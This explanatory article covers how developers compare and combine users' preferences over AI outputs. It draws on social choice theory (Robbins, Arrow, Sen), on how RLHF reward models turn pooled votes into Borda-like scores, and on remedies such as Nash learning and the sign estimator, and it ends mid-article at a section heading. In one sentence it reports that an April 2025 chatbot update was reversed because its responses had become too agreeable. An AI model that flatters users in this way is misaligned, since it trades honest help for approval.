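# Comparing and combining different users' preferences over AI outputs

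## When a choice of AI output requires comparing users

Comparing and combining preferences over AI outputs means choosing one answer, model or policy for people who want different things from it. When a company trains a chatbot on human judgements, sets its default behaviour and decides which versions to keep, many of its decisions please some users at the expense of others. To claim that the gains outweigh the losses, the company has to compare one person's gain with another's loss. Economists call this an interpersonal comparison, and they have disputed since the 1930s whether anyone can make one on scientific grounds. Most of the vocabulary comes from social choice theory, the study of how to combine individual preferences into a collective decision.

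### The retirement of GPT-4o

OpenAI faced a decision of this sort over GPT-4o, which had been the default model for most ChatGPT users. On 7 August 2025 the company began to roll out its successor, GPT-5. The programmer Willison (2025) documented the next day, in *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers*, that each account lost GPT-4o and seven other models as soon as it received GPT-5, with no notice period. A spokesperson said in VentureBeat's *ChatGPT users dismayed as OpenAI pulls popular models GPT-4o, o3 and more* that a single model would save people from choosing one for each task.

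Many users objected. Willison quotes one who relied on GPT-4o for creative collaboration, emotional nuance and role-play, and found GPT-5 different enough to disrupt that work. Within a day Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to restore GPT-4o for Plus subscribers and to watch usage before deciding how long to keep it. By 12 August every paying user had GPT-4o in the menu by default. The Plus plan cost $20 a month, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI brings GPT-4o back as a default for all paying ChatGPT users*. Free users got only GPT-5, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI's Sam Altman brings back GPT-4o and boosts GPT-5 limits*.

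When OpenAI (2026) announced GPT-4o's final retirement, it wrote that it had brought the model back after feedback from "a subset of Plus and Pro users" who needed more time to move some of their work and who preferred the model's conversational style and warmth. It reported that by January 2026 only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o on a given day. It added that newer models had a better personality and more settings for tone, and that retiring GPT-4o would let it concentrate on the models most people use. GPT-4o left ChatGPT on 13 February 2026. Business and education customers kept it in their custom versions of ChatGPT until 3 April, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*.

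OpenAI has published no measure of how strong users' preferences were on either side, so it is unclear whether the episode set a few strong preferences against many weak ones. Altman gave that reading some support when he conceded, in a post quoted in Thurrott's *OpenAI Brings Back its GPT-4o Model to ChatGPT Following GPT-5 Criticism*, that the company had "underestimated how much" people cared about features of GPT-4o. But the 0.1% figure counts only the people who chose the model. It does not measure how much they lost in February, or how much everyone else gained from a simpler menu and a less divided engineering team. The count is also hard to interpret because OpenAI does not state whether the base includes free users, who could not choose GPT-4o when it returned. The figure could still represent many people, since Willison put ChatGPT's weekly users at 700 million in August 2025, and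 0.1% of a base that size would be 700,000.

### One user, one group, everybody

Developers do not need to compare users' preferences when personalisation can give each user a separate output. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* record that since 19 December 2025 each user can adjust how warm and enthusiastic the chatbot is and how much it uses emojis, headers and lists. One person can then have more emojis without affecting anyone else's answers, and the developer does not have to decide whether that person's fondness for them outweighs another's irritation. OpenAI also pointed to the new controls in its reply to people who missed GPT-4o, citing them among its reasons for retiring the model, but it offers no evidence on whether a warmth setting restores what those users valued.

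A group that has to share one answer cannot avoid comparing its members' preferences in this way. OpenAI's *Introducing group chats in ChatGPT* (2025) announced a feature that let several people share one conversation with the chatbot, and suggested using it to find a restaurant that suited everyone's tastes. The group had one set of custom instructions, and ChatGPT did not use its memory of any individual member. If anyone under 18 took part, the system reduced sensitive content for the whole chat, so protecting one member took priority over the preferences of any number of others. OpenAI stopped people from starting new group chats on 9 July 2026 (*Retiring group chats in ChatGPT*), but families still plan holidays together and colleagues still draft shared documents.

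Kopec and Wang's Harvard lecture slides, *Preferences & Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, present the group case as a classroom exercise. Four people vote on a snack, everyone receives the winner, and nobody may trade. In the worked example, a snack bar gets two votes, cheese and a Snickers get one each, and jerky gets none. The members then give their reasons. One is vegan and has a weighty objection to everything except the bar, while another is "(kinda) keto" and would rather avoid the bar. The vote counts a dietary commitment and a passing taste equally.

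Decisions that apply to everybody are even harder to divide among users, and training is the clearest example. *Aggregation*, a chapter of a Stanford textbook on learning from human preferences, points out that the people who judge a model's responses during training may disagree about which response is better, but the developer has to make one model from their judgments. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* contain several examples of the result. In August 2024 the company released a version of GPT-4o that ChatGPT users "tend to prefer", though some may not have preferred it. In April 2025 it reversed another update within days because the responses had become too agreeable, which also took them away from any users who had enjoyed them.

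Defaults constrain users less, since users can change many of them. In January 2026 OpenAI shortened one model's standard thinking time after observing that users prefer faster replies, but it kept a longer setting available. Defaults still matter because people often don't change them. Willison observes that many users stayed on GPT-4o, the default, and never tried the stronger models in the menu.

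Even when users can change many settings, they cannot all get everything they want. OpenAI's rules for model behaviour include a "root" level that nothing in a conversation can override. Computing power is also scarce, so capacity used for one group's favourite model is unavailable to everyone else. Altman said GPT-4.5 would go only to subscribers on the expensive Pro plan because it used so many processors.

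Some people also care about what others receive. *Aggregation* calls such preferences "nosy" and gives the example of someone who does not want anybody to see instructions for building a bomb. Changing the settings on that person's own account cannot satisfy this preference. Personalisation works when preferences are private (each user cares only about their own output) and separate outputs are affordable. Otherwise, the developer has to choose for people who disagree, unless one option is better for all of them.

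### Three invented users

In an invented example, a company has three users and can keep only one of three models, A, B and C. The table shows how much more, in dollars, each user values each model than the one they like least.

| User (invented) | Annual income | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | $200,000 | $30 | $0 | $15 |
| Ben | $25,000 | $0 | $8 | $6 |
| Caro | $40,000 | $0 | $10 | $5 |
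| Sum | | $30 | $18 | $26 |

The users disagree about every pair of models, so no model is best for everyone. In majority votes, B beats A two to one, with Ben and Caro preferring B and Ana preferring A. B also beats C two to one, and C beats A. The vote therefore ranks the models B, C, A, while the dollar sums rank them in the reverse order, A, C, B.

If the company could run both A and B and let people choose, Ana would take A, Ben and Caro would take B, and the total value would be $48. That is $18 more than with A alone, so the company should spend at most $18 to keep B as well, provided that dollars of value to different people can be added at all.

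### What the numbers mean

An **ordinal preference** is a ranking. It shows that Ana prefers A to C, but not by how much. A **utility function** assigns each option a number, with higher numbers for better options. Berdoz and Wattenhofer (2024), in *Can an AI Agent Safely Run a Government?*, cite a theorem by the economist Gérard Debreu that such a function exists if a person can compare all the options and the comparisons are consistent and do not jump abruptly between nearly identical options. In that case, infinitely many such functions exist. If only the ranking matters, the numbers 30, 0 and 15 describe Ana's preferences just as well as 3, 1 and 2, or 1,000, 0 and 1.

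**Cardinal utility** carries more information because differences between the numbers show strength of preference. One standard way to measure these differences is to ask about gambles. If Ana's 30, 0 and 15 are cardinal utilities, she is indifferent between getting C for certain and tossing a coin between A and B. Kopec and Wang had their students do something similar with the snacks. One instructor gave the bar 0.6 and the Snickers 0.3, so he should be indifferent between getting the Snickers for certain and tossing a coin between the bar and nothing.

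Gambles still leave two things open, the zero point and the size of the unit. If u describes a person's choices, so does

v = a·u + b, for any positive number a and any number b.

Temperature scales can also differ in their zero and unit, and Kopec and Wang use them as an analogy. We can convert 68 degrees Fahrenheit to 20 degrees Celsius because both scales measure the same quantity and a known formula connects them. But no known formula converts 15 on Ana's scale into a number on Ben's.

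This would not matter if the developer only wanted to predict what each user will do. Halving all of Ana's numbers doesn't change her ranking of A above C above B or which gambles she accepts, but it does change the sums.

| Ana's numbers multiplied by | Ana's values for A, B, C | Sum for A | Sum for B | Sum for C | Largest sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30, 0, 15 | 30 | 18 | 26 | A |
| 1/2 | 15, 0, 7.5 | 15 | 18 | 18.5 | C |
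| 1/3 | 10, 0, 5 | 10 | 18 | 16 | B |

A has the largest sum when the multiplier is above 11/15, B when it is below 7/15, and C when it is in between, so the choice of unit determines which model wins. Ana would make the same choices among the models in every row, so no record of those choices could show which row is right.

An interpersonal comparison supplies what is missing, and it comes in two main forms. **Unit comparability** means that the gains and losses of different people can be measured in one unit. A developer with unit comparability may still change the unit, but only for everyone at once:

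vᵢ = a·uᵢ + bᵢ, with the same a for every user i.

The total gain from moving from one option to another is then multiplied by a, and its sign cannot change. Each user's constant bᵢ drops out because it adds the same amount to every option. Setting every user's worst option at zero, as the table does, therefore does not affect comparisons of sums.

**Level comparability** means that one can tell which of two people is better off, which a developer must know to help whoever is worst off. Adding a constant to one user's numbers can change this comparison. Suppose the developer picks the model whose lowest number is highest. In the table, that is C, with a minimum of 5 against 0 for A and B. If we add 10 to each of Ana's numbers, all three sums rise by 10 and their order stays the same, but the minimum for B becomes 8 and B wins. The zeros mark only each user's own worst option, so they don't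 show whether Ana with her worst model is better or worse off than Ben with his. Unit comparability therefore does not imply level comparability. The reverse doesn't hold either, since one may be able to tell who is worse off without being able to measure by how much.

### Robbins, Arrow and Sen

The classic objection to all such comparisons comes from the economist Lionel Robbins, in *An Essay on the Nature and Significance of Economic Science* (1932). He was disputing the argument that moving income from rich to poor raises total satisfaction because an extra pound means less to the rich. Robbins accepted that a person's choices reveal an order of preference, but he denied that observation or introspection could test whether one person's satisfaction is greater than another's. People make such judgements all the time, but he thought they rest on ethics, not economic science. In the invented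 example, we can observe that Ana is willing to choose A over C and that Caro prefers B, but we cannot observe that A does more for Ana than B does for Caro.

Disciplines still disagree about whether utility can be compared between people. Kopec and Wang quote a 2021 remark by computer scientists that the existence of comparable cardinal utility "is rarely disputed", and a 2022 statement by an economist that such comparisons are "scientifically impossible in economics". Their slides also outline a reply to Robbins. Suppose each member of a group knows what it would be like to be another member, with that member's tastes, and to receive a given snack. Each can then rank combinations of person and snack, for example whether it is better to be the vegan with the bar or the keto dieter with the cheese. If everyone can rank these combinations and gambles over them, and all their rankings agree,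 comparisons between them are unproblematic.

Those conditions are hard to meet for four students in a room, and much harder for millions of strangers who use one chatbot. Still, the reply shows that evidence about why people want what they want would help.

Robbins's argument also doesn't let a company avoid comparing users. *Welfarist Control Design* (Hall, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial for engineers who build automated systems to share out scarce resources, argues that any index of fairness that selects an outcome inherently compares the benefits and losses of individuals. A developer who picks the model with the highest average rating makes the same kind of comparison. If one accepts Robbins's objection, the choice of units for that comparison is a value judgement, and someone has to take responsibility for it.

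Kenneth Arrow's *Social Choice and Individual Values* (1951) shows the limits of working from individual rankings alone, without comparisons between users. With three or more options, no rule can turn every combination of individual rankings into a consistent group ranking while meeting three conditions. If everyone prefers one option to another, the group must too. The group's order of two options must depend only on how individuals order those two (independence of irrelevant alternatives). And no single person's preferences may prevail every time, whatever the others want.

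Majority voting produces a consistent order for the invented users, but it would not do so for every group. Suppose Ana still ranked the models A, C, B, but Ben ranked them C, B, A and Caro ranked them B, A, C. One majority would then place A above C, another C above B, and a third B above A. Whichever model the company kept, two of the three users would prefer the same alternative. Arrow's result means that no rule based on rankings can guarantee a good outcome for every possible set of users, although some votes will avoid this problem. A designer must therefore give up one of the conditions or bring in more information.

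Amartya Sen worked out which information helps, and showed in *Collective Choice and Social Welfare* (1970) that strength of preference alone does not. Under independence of irrelevant alternatives, the group's order of A and B can depend only on each user's two numbers for A and B. If every user's scale has its own arbitrary zero and unit, stretching and shifting the scale can turn those two numbers into any other two in the same order. For example, Ana's 30 and 0 can become 1 and 0. A rule that ignores such changes can therefore respond only to which number is larger, which means it uses only each user's ranking, and Arrow's theorem applies again.

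Comparisons between people break the deadlock, and different comparisons permit different rules.

| What the developer can compare | Changes to the numbers that lose no information | Rules that become available |
|---|---|---|
| Rankings only | Any order-preserving change, separately for each user | None that meets Arrow's conditions |
| Each user's own strength of preference | Own unit and own zero for each user | None that meets Arrow's conditions |
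| Gains and losses across users (unit comparability) | One common unit, own zero for each user | Choose the largest sum |
| Positions across users (level comparability) | One common order-preserving change for all users | Help the worst off |
| Both gains and positions | One common unit and one common zero | Either of these rules |

Berdoz and Wattenhofer show how narrow the field becomes in a formal model of an AI system that makes decisions for a society. Under a standard set of conditions, including equal treatment of all individuals, they report that the rules in question can be represented by one formula, the power mean:

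W = ((u₁^q + … + uₙ^q) / n)^(1/q)

Setting q to 1 gives the average. As q falls, low values count for more, and at minus infinity only the worst-off person counts. On this account, the choice of q depends mostly on which comparisons between people are meaningful, rather than on how a developer weighs total benefit against concern for the badly off. A developer therefore cannot choose to count only the worst-off person when the data contain no information about levels. Even where sums are meaningful, using them needs a justification, such as the economist John Harsanyi's argument from preferences over gambles.

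Users' scores can be made comparable by rescaling them so that every user's scores have the same range, but an example from Hall and colleagues shows that this violates independence of irrelevant alternatives. Two people score options x, y and z, and lower is better. Their scores are 2 and 4 for x, 4 and 2 for y, and 3 and 3 for z. Dividing each person's scores by that person's range, which is 2 for both, gives x and y the same total of 3. If only the scores for z change, to 1 and 8, the ranges become 3 and 6. The totals are then 4/3 for x and 5/3 for y, so x wins, even though neither person has changed their scores for x or y. Someone who can add or alter an option could therefore manipulate how the others rank.

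Money is another candidate for the common unit, and the invented example already uses it. Its total of $30 for A assumes that utility can be transferred between people one for one in cash, a condition economists call transferable utility. Under this assumption, a dollar of value to Ana counts as much as a dollar of value to Ben, whose income is one eighth of hers.

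## What pooled votes assume about strength of preference

The usual training method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), asks people which of two responses they prefer and turns many of these choices into a numerical score for each response. Each choice is ordinal, meaning it records which response a person prefers but not by how much. The differences between scores do have sizes, which come from an assumption about how randomly people choose.

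### From choices to scores

The developer shows many people pairs of responses to the same prompt and records which response each person prefers. It pools these choices, usually without tracking who made which. It then trains a **reward model**, a second model that predicts people's choices by scoring each response. Finally, it trains the chatbot to produce high-scoring responses, while limiting how far the chatbot drifts from its earlier behaviour.

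The reward model needs a rule that connects scores with choices, and the standard one is the **Bradley-Terry model**. It assumes that people choose partly at random, and that the chance of picking X over Y depends on the gap in utility:

P(X over Y) = σ(u(X) − u(Y)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

A score gap of 0 gives a 50% chance of winning, a gap of 1 gives 73%, a gap of 2 gives 88% and a gap of 6 gives 99.8%. Training applies the formula in reverse, so if X wins 88% of its comparisons with Y, the reward model scores X about 2 units higher.

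Inferring strength of preference from how often X is chosen is reasonable for one person who faces the same choice many times. For a crowd, an 88% vote for X has many possible explanations. Everyone may prefer X by 2 units, or 88% of people may always pick X while the other 12% always pick Y, in which case the vote doesn't measure how much either side cares. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) describes the fitted scores as the utility function of a "mythical" user, whose tastes best explain everyone's choices but may not match those of any real person.

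### Sixty against forty

Suppose 60% of users favour response X by 2 units and 40% favour response Y by 6. Everyone chooses according to the Bradley-Terry formula.

| Group | Share of users | Utility of X minus Y | Chance of choosing X | Added to the vote for X | Added to the average utility gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X's supporters | 60% | +2 | 88.1% | 52.8 points | +1.2 |
| Y's supporters | 40% | −6 | 0.2% | 0.1 points | −2.4 |
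| Everyone | 100% | | | 52.9% | −1.2 |

X wins about 53% of the pooled vote, so the reward model scores it 0.12 units above Y and training pushes the chatbot towards X. Yet average utility is 1.2 units higher with Y.

The two measures disagree because the logistic curve flattens. Someone who favours a response by 2 units picks it 88% of the time, which is 38 points more than a coin toss. Someone who favours it by 6 units picks it almost always, which is almost 50 points more. Tripling the strength of a preference increases its effect on the vote by less than a third. *The Sign Estimator* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2025) gives a starker case, in which 70% of users favour an option by 1 unit and 30% oppose it by a much larger amount. The option gets at least 51% of the vote however much the minority would lose.

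*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) gives a hypothetical example of how this could hurt people. A company trains a college admissions chatbot on feedback from students, most of whom come from high-income families. Most of the students would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to mention it less. The majority gains slightly, while some poorer students never learn how they could afford college.

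A limit on the weight given to strong preferences is also defensible. Siththaranjan and colleagues themselves warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences "could be quite dangerous", and few developers would want a handful of fanatics to outweigh everyone else. But this limit comes from the shape of a curve that developers adopted to predict choices, and it applies to a poor student's need for aid and a fanatic's obsession alike.

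### Why the scores follow Borda

With more than two responses, the pooled scores follow a voting rule called the Borda count. A response's **Borda score** is the average rate at which people prefer it to the alternatives. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that a Bradley-Terry reward model ranks responses by their Borda scores when users differ in ways that the model's inputs don't record.

The core of the proof is short. At the best fit, no small change to any response's score improves the match with the data. For each response a, this requires

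Σ σ(r(a) − r(c)) = Σ p(a, c), summed over every other response c,

where r is the fitted score and p(a, c) is the share of choices that favour a over c. The left side adds up the win rates that the model predicts for a, and the right side adds up the actual ones. A response with a higher score has a higher predicted total, because σ rises with the gap. Its actual total must then be higher too, and so must its Borda score.

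Suppose the three invented users, Ana, Ben and Caro, always choose the model they value more. Then B wins two thirds of its comparisons, C wins half and A wins a third. The fitted scores are about 0.47 for B, 0 for C and −0.47 for A. These scores imply that B beats A 72% of the time and C 61% of the time. The actual rate is 67% in both cases, so the fit matches only B's average win rate. A comes last even though the users' dollar values for it have the largest total. If Ana valued A at $30,000 instead of $30, she would make the same choices and A would get the same score.

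The same paper explains why by showing that, when people choose without error, a response's Borda score equals its average percentile in users' own rankings. The fit therefore depends only on how many alternatives a response beats in each user's ranking, not on how much each user gains from it.

The proof assumes unlimited data, pairs drawn uniformly at random and a reward model that can give each response any score. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) extends the result to direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the chatbot on people's choices without a separate reward model. The paper also covers the case where the developer shows some responses more often than others. A response's Borda score then depends most on how it does against the responses shown most often.

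This makes the result depend on how the developer collects data. In an example from Shirali and colleagues, users are split evenly between two types, whose utilities for three responses are as follows.

| Response | First type | Second type | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 6 | 3 | 4.5 |
| Q | 1 | 9 | 5 |
| R | 4 | 4 | 4 |

P and Q almost tie when people compare them directly. But P beats R 57% of the time and Q beats R only 52% of the time, so P gains on Q when R appears more often. Raising R's share of the sampled responses from 2% to 4% moves P ahead of Q, even though nobody's preferences have changed and Q still has the higher average. This reversal occurs even with unlimited data.

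Shirali and colleagues looked for the same problem in 1,519 questions from Pew Research Center surveys of Americans. They treated each answer as an option and estimated how much different groups valued it. For 306 questions (20%), changing how often each option appeared could have altered the Borda ranking, and for 136 of these it could have changed the top option. One question asked 5,101 people how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle for their next purchase, and no political group ranked the Borda winner first. These figures suggest that the problem also occurs outside contrived examples, but the researchers inferred each group's utilities from the shares of its members who gave each answer, so their estimates of strength also depend on a choice model.

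Siththaranjan and colleagues show that Borda scores and average utility rank responses the same way if the differences between individual users' utilities and the average are independent between responses and follow the same distribution for every response, except for some unusual distributions. Chatbot responses are unlikely to meet this condition in general, since people disagree far more about a political joke than about the capital of France.

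### Randomness as the common unit

Even the claim that Y has the higher average utility in the 60/40 case depends on a comparison between people. The Bradley-Terry formula has no separate term for how randomly each person chooses. A fuller version would be

P(user i picks X over Y) = σ((uᵢ(X) − uᵢ(Y)) / sᵢ),

where sᵢ is the amount of randomness, or noise, in that user's choices. Someone with a gap of 4 and noise of 2 chooses exactly like someone with a gap of 2 and noise of 1. Choices reveal only the ratio, and the standard model sets the noise to 1 for everyone. It therefore measures each person's utility in units of that person's own randomness.

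As a result, users who choose more consistently count for more. Suppose two users would both gain 2 units from X on some true common scale, but one has noise of 1 and the other has noise of 4. The first picks X 88% of the time and the second 62%, so the model treats the first user's preference as a gap of 2 and the second's as a gap of 0.5.

The flattening curve only partly offsets this advantage. The first user moves the vote 38 points from an even split and the second moves it 12, a ratio of about three to one, while their measured utilities differ by four to one. Aouad and colleagues derive a more general result for rewards that are weighted sums of a response's features, when differences between responses are normally distributed. The fitted reward is then a weighted average of users' utilities, with smaller weights for more decisive users. In their formula, the weight of the most decisive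 users shrinks about as fast as their measured utility grows, so their influence levels off at a fixed amount. The paper's conclusion that these users are ignored in the limit is therefore too strong.

In the 60/40 case, which response comes out better can depend on the assumption that both groups' choices are equally noisy. In the table, everyone's choices stay the same, and only the noise of Y's supporters relative to X's changes. Utilities are in units of the noise of X's supporters.

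| Noise of Y's supporters | What each would gain from Y | Average utility | Pooled vote for X |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as X's supporters | 6 | Y ahead by 1.2 | 53% |
| Half as much | 3 | Tie | 53% |
| A third as much | 2 | X ahead by 0.4 | 53% |

If Y's supporters don't have stronger preferences but simply read carefully and know what they prefer, X may be the better choice. The choices don't show which row is true. Asking each person to repeat the comparison a thousand times would give a precise estimate of that person's ratio of utility to noise, but not of either quantity separately.

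Equal noise is a reasonable working assumption if the noise in people's choices is unrelated to what they prefer and how strongly. Dividing by the noise then shrinks the gains on both sides in the same proportion, so the response with the higher average stays ahead. But people may choose inconsistently because they are tired, skim the responses, know little about the topic or are reading in a second language, and some of these conditions probably affect what they want. If second-language readers prefer simpler answers and judge less consistently, the standard model will understate their preference for simplicity.

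The overall level of noise also affects the pooled ranking, even when it is equal for everyone. In the example with P, Q and R, P ranks first when all three responses appear equally often. Shirali and colleagues found that doubling everyone's noise puts Q ahead, even though the utilities stay the same.

Equal noise is therefore hard to defend as a fact about users. It can serve as a convention, but a developer who adopts it makes the kind of value judgement Robbins described, and should be able to explain why consistency deserves extra weight. The studies of average utility discussed here, by Gölz and colleagues, Shirali and colleagues, and Aouad and colleagues, do not test the assumption, because their models give every user the same amount of noise.

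### When the scores override agreement

A weaker requirement is that the scores respect preferences everyone shares, which involves no comparison of strength. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) tests RLHF against two such conditions. Pareto optimality, one of Arrow's conditions, here means that if everyone prefers one response to another, the preferred response gets the higher score. Pairwise majority consistency requires the reward model to produce a ranking that agrees with the majority on every pair, if such a ranking exists and the model can produce it.

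Borda scores satisfy the first condition but not the second. But real reward models cannot give each response an arbitrary score, because they have to score new responses from the features of those responses. Ge and colleagues study the simplest case, in which the score and each user's utility are both weighted sums of features. They prove that the Bradley-Terry fit then violates both conditions on some data, as does any method that minimises a loss from a broad class of convex functions.

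Their counterexample uses two features, which we can call detail and warmth. Response a has 2 units of detail and 1 of warmth, b has 1 of each, and c has neither. One group of users values both features equally and ranks the responses a, b, c. A smaller group cares only about having less detail and ranks them c, b, a. The best-fitting reward model scores a above b and b above c by equal amounts, which it can do only by rewarding detail and ignoring warmth. Ge and colleagues then add a copy of each response, so similar to the original that it barely changes the fit. Suppose the copy of c has 0.01 units less detail and 0.02 more warmth. Both groups prefer the copy to c, but the reward model scores it lower because it has less detail.

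Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, offer an intuition for this failure. When users disagree, large score gaps increase the loss because they make some users' choices look very unlikely. Disagreement therefore limits the overall size of the scores. Within that limit, the fit favors comparisons that are frequent or involve large differences, and can get a small difference wrong even when everyone agrees about it.

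More flexible reward models do not necessarily solve the problem. Hollender and Kraiczy show that Pareto optimality can still fail when the score is a polynomial of any fixed degree, or comes from a neural network with one hidden layer of fixed width and bounded parameters. They also show that Pareto optimality holds for weighted sums when the comparisons cover all directions of difference evenly and the two responses always differ by the same amount, but majority consistency can fail even under these idealised conditions.

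The proofs only construct cases where these violations occur, so it is unclear how often they occur in deployed systems. Hollender and Kraiczy also note that unanimity becomes less likely as the number of raters grows, so a violation of Pareto optimality matters more when a developer combines a few principles, such as helpfulness and honesty, than when it pools the preferences of thousands of people.

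Ge and colleagues design a voting rule for weighted-sum rewards that meets both of these conditions, and *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) reports an algorithm with fewer violations than the Bradley-Terry fit on both synthetic and real data. But neither condition depends on how strong people's preferences are. In the 60/40 case, majority consistency requires X to win, as it does in the pooled vote.

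### How much average utility is at stake

Gölz and colleagues measure how bad the outcome can get for users on average with **distortion**, the worst-case ratio between the best achievable average utility and the average utility a method delivers. A distortion of 1 is perfect, and a distortion of 2 means that in the worst case users get half the average utility they could have had.

The model puts each user's utilities between 0 and 1 and gives all users the same parameter β, which measures how decisively they choose. The chance of picking X over Y is σ(β(u(X) − u(Y))). The 60/40 case can be modeled with β = 6, where X's supporters get 1/3 from X and 0 from Y, and Y's supporters get 0 from X and 1 from Y. Average utility is then 0.2 with X and 0.4 with Y, so choosing X gives a ratio of 2.

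The main results, for large β, are as follows.

| Method | Distortion with no limit on drift | Distortion with a limit on drift from the original model |
|---|---|---|
| RLHF or DPO | At least about β, at most of order β² | Can grow exponentially with β, or without any bound for some ways of choosing pairs |
| Nash learning from human feedback | About β/2 | About β/2 |
| Any method, with one anonymous comparison per user | At least about β/2 | At least about β/2 |

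Nash learning is an alternative to RLHF that doesn't use a reward model. It looks for a mix of responses that no other permitted mix would beat in the pooled vote. The last row of the table shows that some loss is unavoidable, because pooled choices don't contain enough information to identify the best response.

Gölz and colleagues illustrate the bound with users who would pick their worst possible option over their best only 1% of the time. In this case, β is about 4.6 and Nash learning has a distortion of at most 2.34. For RLHF without a limit on drift, the upper bound is the square of 2.34, about 5.5.

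The exponential losses arise when people mostly compare responses that the chatbot will rarely give. If nearly every comparison involves response c, but the limit on drift prevents the chatbot from producing c often, the choice between a and b depends on how each did against c. The one that did slightly better may be much worse for users on average. Developers could avoid this mismatch by collecting comparisons of responses the chatbot actually produces. Gölz and colleagues leave open how much that would improve the guarantee.

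The same analysis applies to public rankings of models. Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two anonymous models, ranks models by fitting a single Bradley-Terry model to its users' votes. It shows new and highly ranked models more often than others. Gölz and colleagues warn that, for some ways of selecting pairs, the top-ranked model could be worse for the average user than another model, with no limit on how many times worse. They do not show that this has happened.

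One weakness of distortion is that it is a ratio, so it depends on where each user's zero lies. Suppose X's supporters get 1 from X and 2/3 from Y, rather than 1/3 and 0. They make the same choices and still gain 1/3 from getting X instead of Y, but average utility is now 0.6 with X and 0.8 with Y, and the ratio falls from 2 to 1.33. Unit comparability is enough to show that Y is better by 0.2 on average in both versions. The ratio also requires a common zero point, which no set of choices can reveal.

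The bounds also don't guarantee that Nash learning will account for a minority's strong preferences. If X and Y were the only options in the 60/40 case, it would pick X, because X wins the vote.

### Keeping track of who voted

Shirali and colleagues propose collecting more information about the people who make the comparisons. They aim to maximize the average reward across users. They justify this goal by arguing that choices don't reveal the zero point of each user's reward scale, and that under mild conditions, any rule whose ranking doesn't depend on those zero points must be a weighted sum of users' rewards. Equal weights are then the natural default, though the researchers accept that a policymaker may want to give disadvantaged people more weight.

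The developer cannot recover this average from anonymous choices, but even a little information about voters helps. Suppose the developer asks each user in the 60/40 case to compare X and Y twice, and the two answers are independent. If all users were alike and chose X 53% of the time, 28% of them would pick X both times. With the two groups, 46.5% do. The higher share shows that most of the disagreement is between people rather than from individuals wavering. Shirali and colleagues use linked pairs of answers to estimate how much users differ, then use that estimate to correct DPO. The correction is only approximate, and people who remember their first answer may repeat it.

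If every type of user judges every pair, an exact method exists, but it discards most of the data because it uses only the pairs on which all types agree. In the 60/40 case, a representative panel of five has three supporters of X and two of Y. Y's supporters almost never waver, so unanimous panels favour Y about 400 times as often as X. This is the correct answer, but only about one panel in 590 would be unanimous. Shirali and colleagues study a broad class of methods that train the chatbot directly on the choices. They prove that with more than three types of user, any method in this class that reliably finds the best policy must also discard every disagreement.

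The researchers tested the exact method by fine-tuning Llama-3-8B, an open model from Meta, on data from three simulated types of user who preferred long, short and medium-length text. The reward model agreed with the true average reward on 93.9% of test cases, compared with 89.6% for standard training, and DPO improved from 67.4% to 71.7%. To get enough unanimous labels, they redrew the simulated users' choices until all three agreed, which would be expensive with real people. They suggest a more practical option of training a separate reward model for each type and averaging the scores. This uses all the data but requires more training and storage, and the developer must know which type each person belongs to.

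Developers can also look for disagreement without knowing who voted. Siththaranjan and colleagues train a reward model to estimate a range of utilities for each response instead of a single score. They tested it on a dataset in which some labels reflected helpfulness and others harmlessness, without marking which were which. In one version of the method, the responses explained 89% of the variation in utility for the helpfulness labels and 77% for the harmlessness labels, but only 53% for the two combined. A developer could tell from this drop that the labels mixed different standards.

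They then used the range to score responses pessimistically. A standard reward model trained on the combined data scored the harmful response higher for 25.1% of prompts designed to elicit one. The best pessimistic version did so for 13.4%, though its accuracy in judging helpfulness fell from 68.2% to 66.2%. Pessimistic scoring gives extra weight to whichever standard or group gives a response the lowest score. That may be right for safety, but it is a further judgement about whose preferences should count.

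### The sign estimator

Aouad and colleagues propose a fix that works with anonymous data, called the sign estimator, which changes how training penalises the reward model's mistakes. The standard loss fits the model to the percentage of people who choose each response, so the size of the majority affects the scores. The sign estimator is designed only to score the more popular response higher in as many comparisons as possible.

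Pooling votes recovers the ranking by average utility if users' preferences are symmetric around the average, so that for every user who likes a response more than average, another likes it less than average by the same amount. If a majority prefers one response to another, that response then also has the higher average utility. Many economic models of choice assume a symmetric distribution, such as the normal. When utilities are weighted sums of features, the estimator's error shrinks roughly with the cube root of the number of comparisons, so halving the error takes about eight times as much data.

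The 60/40 case violates the assumption. The average gap is −1.2, so X's supporters are 3.2 units above it and Y's supporters are 4.8 below. X still wins 53% of the vote, and the sign estimator chooses X, as the standard method does. It can't correct the error that arises when a majority with a mild preference outvotes a minority with a strong one, which is when strength of preference matters most.

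The sign estimator may still improve on standard training when preferences are less lopsided. Aouad and colleagues tested it on 200 simulated people, each based on a real person's answers to about 500 survey questions. GPT-4o-mini estimated how likely each simulated person was to prefer each response in 43,834 pairs. The researchers fitted utilities to these probabilities, treated the average utilities as the truth and trained reward models on simulated choices. The sign estimator disagreed with the true average on less than 8% of pairs, compared with about 13% for the standard method. The angle between the estimated and true feature weights fell from 63 to 41 degrees. The simulated preferences did not satisfy the symmetry assumption exactly, so the method seems to tolerate some departure from it. But the true average came from GPT-4o-mini's probabilities, with the same noise for everyone,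 so the result cannot show whether real users' preferences are comparable in that unit.

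## Measuring strength of preference in money

A record of choices shows which output each user prefers and, at best, how consistently they choose it. To learn how much the output matters to them, a developer can ask what they would give up for it. Economists usually ask for an amount of money, because people are used to comparing purchases and the amount can be adjusted to match the strength of the preference. The dollar values of the three invented users, Ana, Ben and Caro, would have to come from a question like this, and the answers depend heavily on how the developer asks it.

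### Three ways to ask

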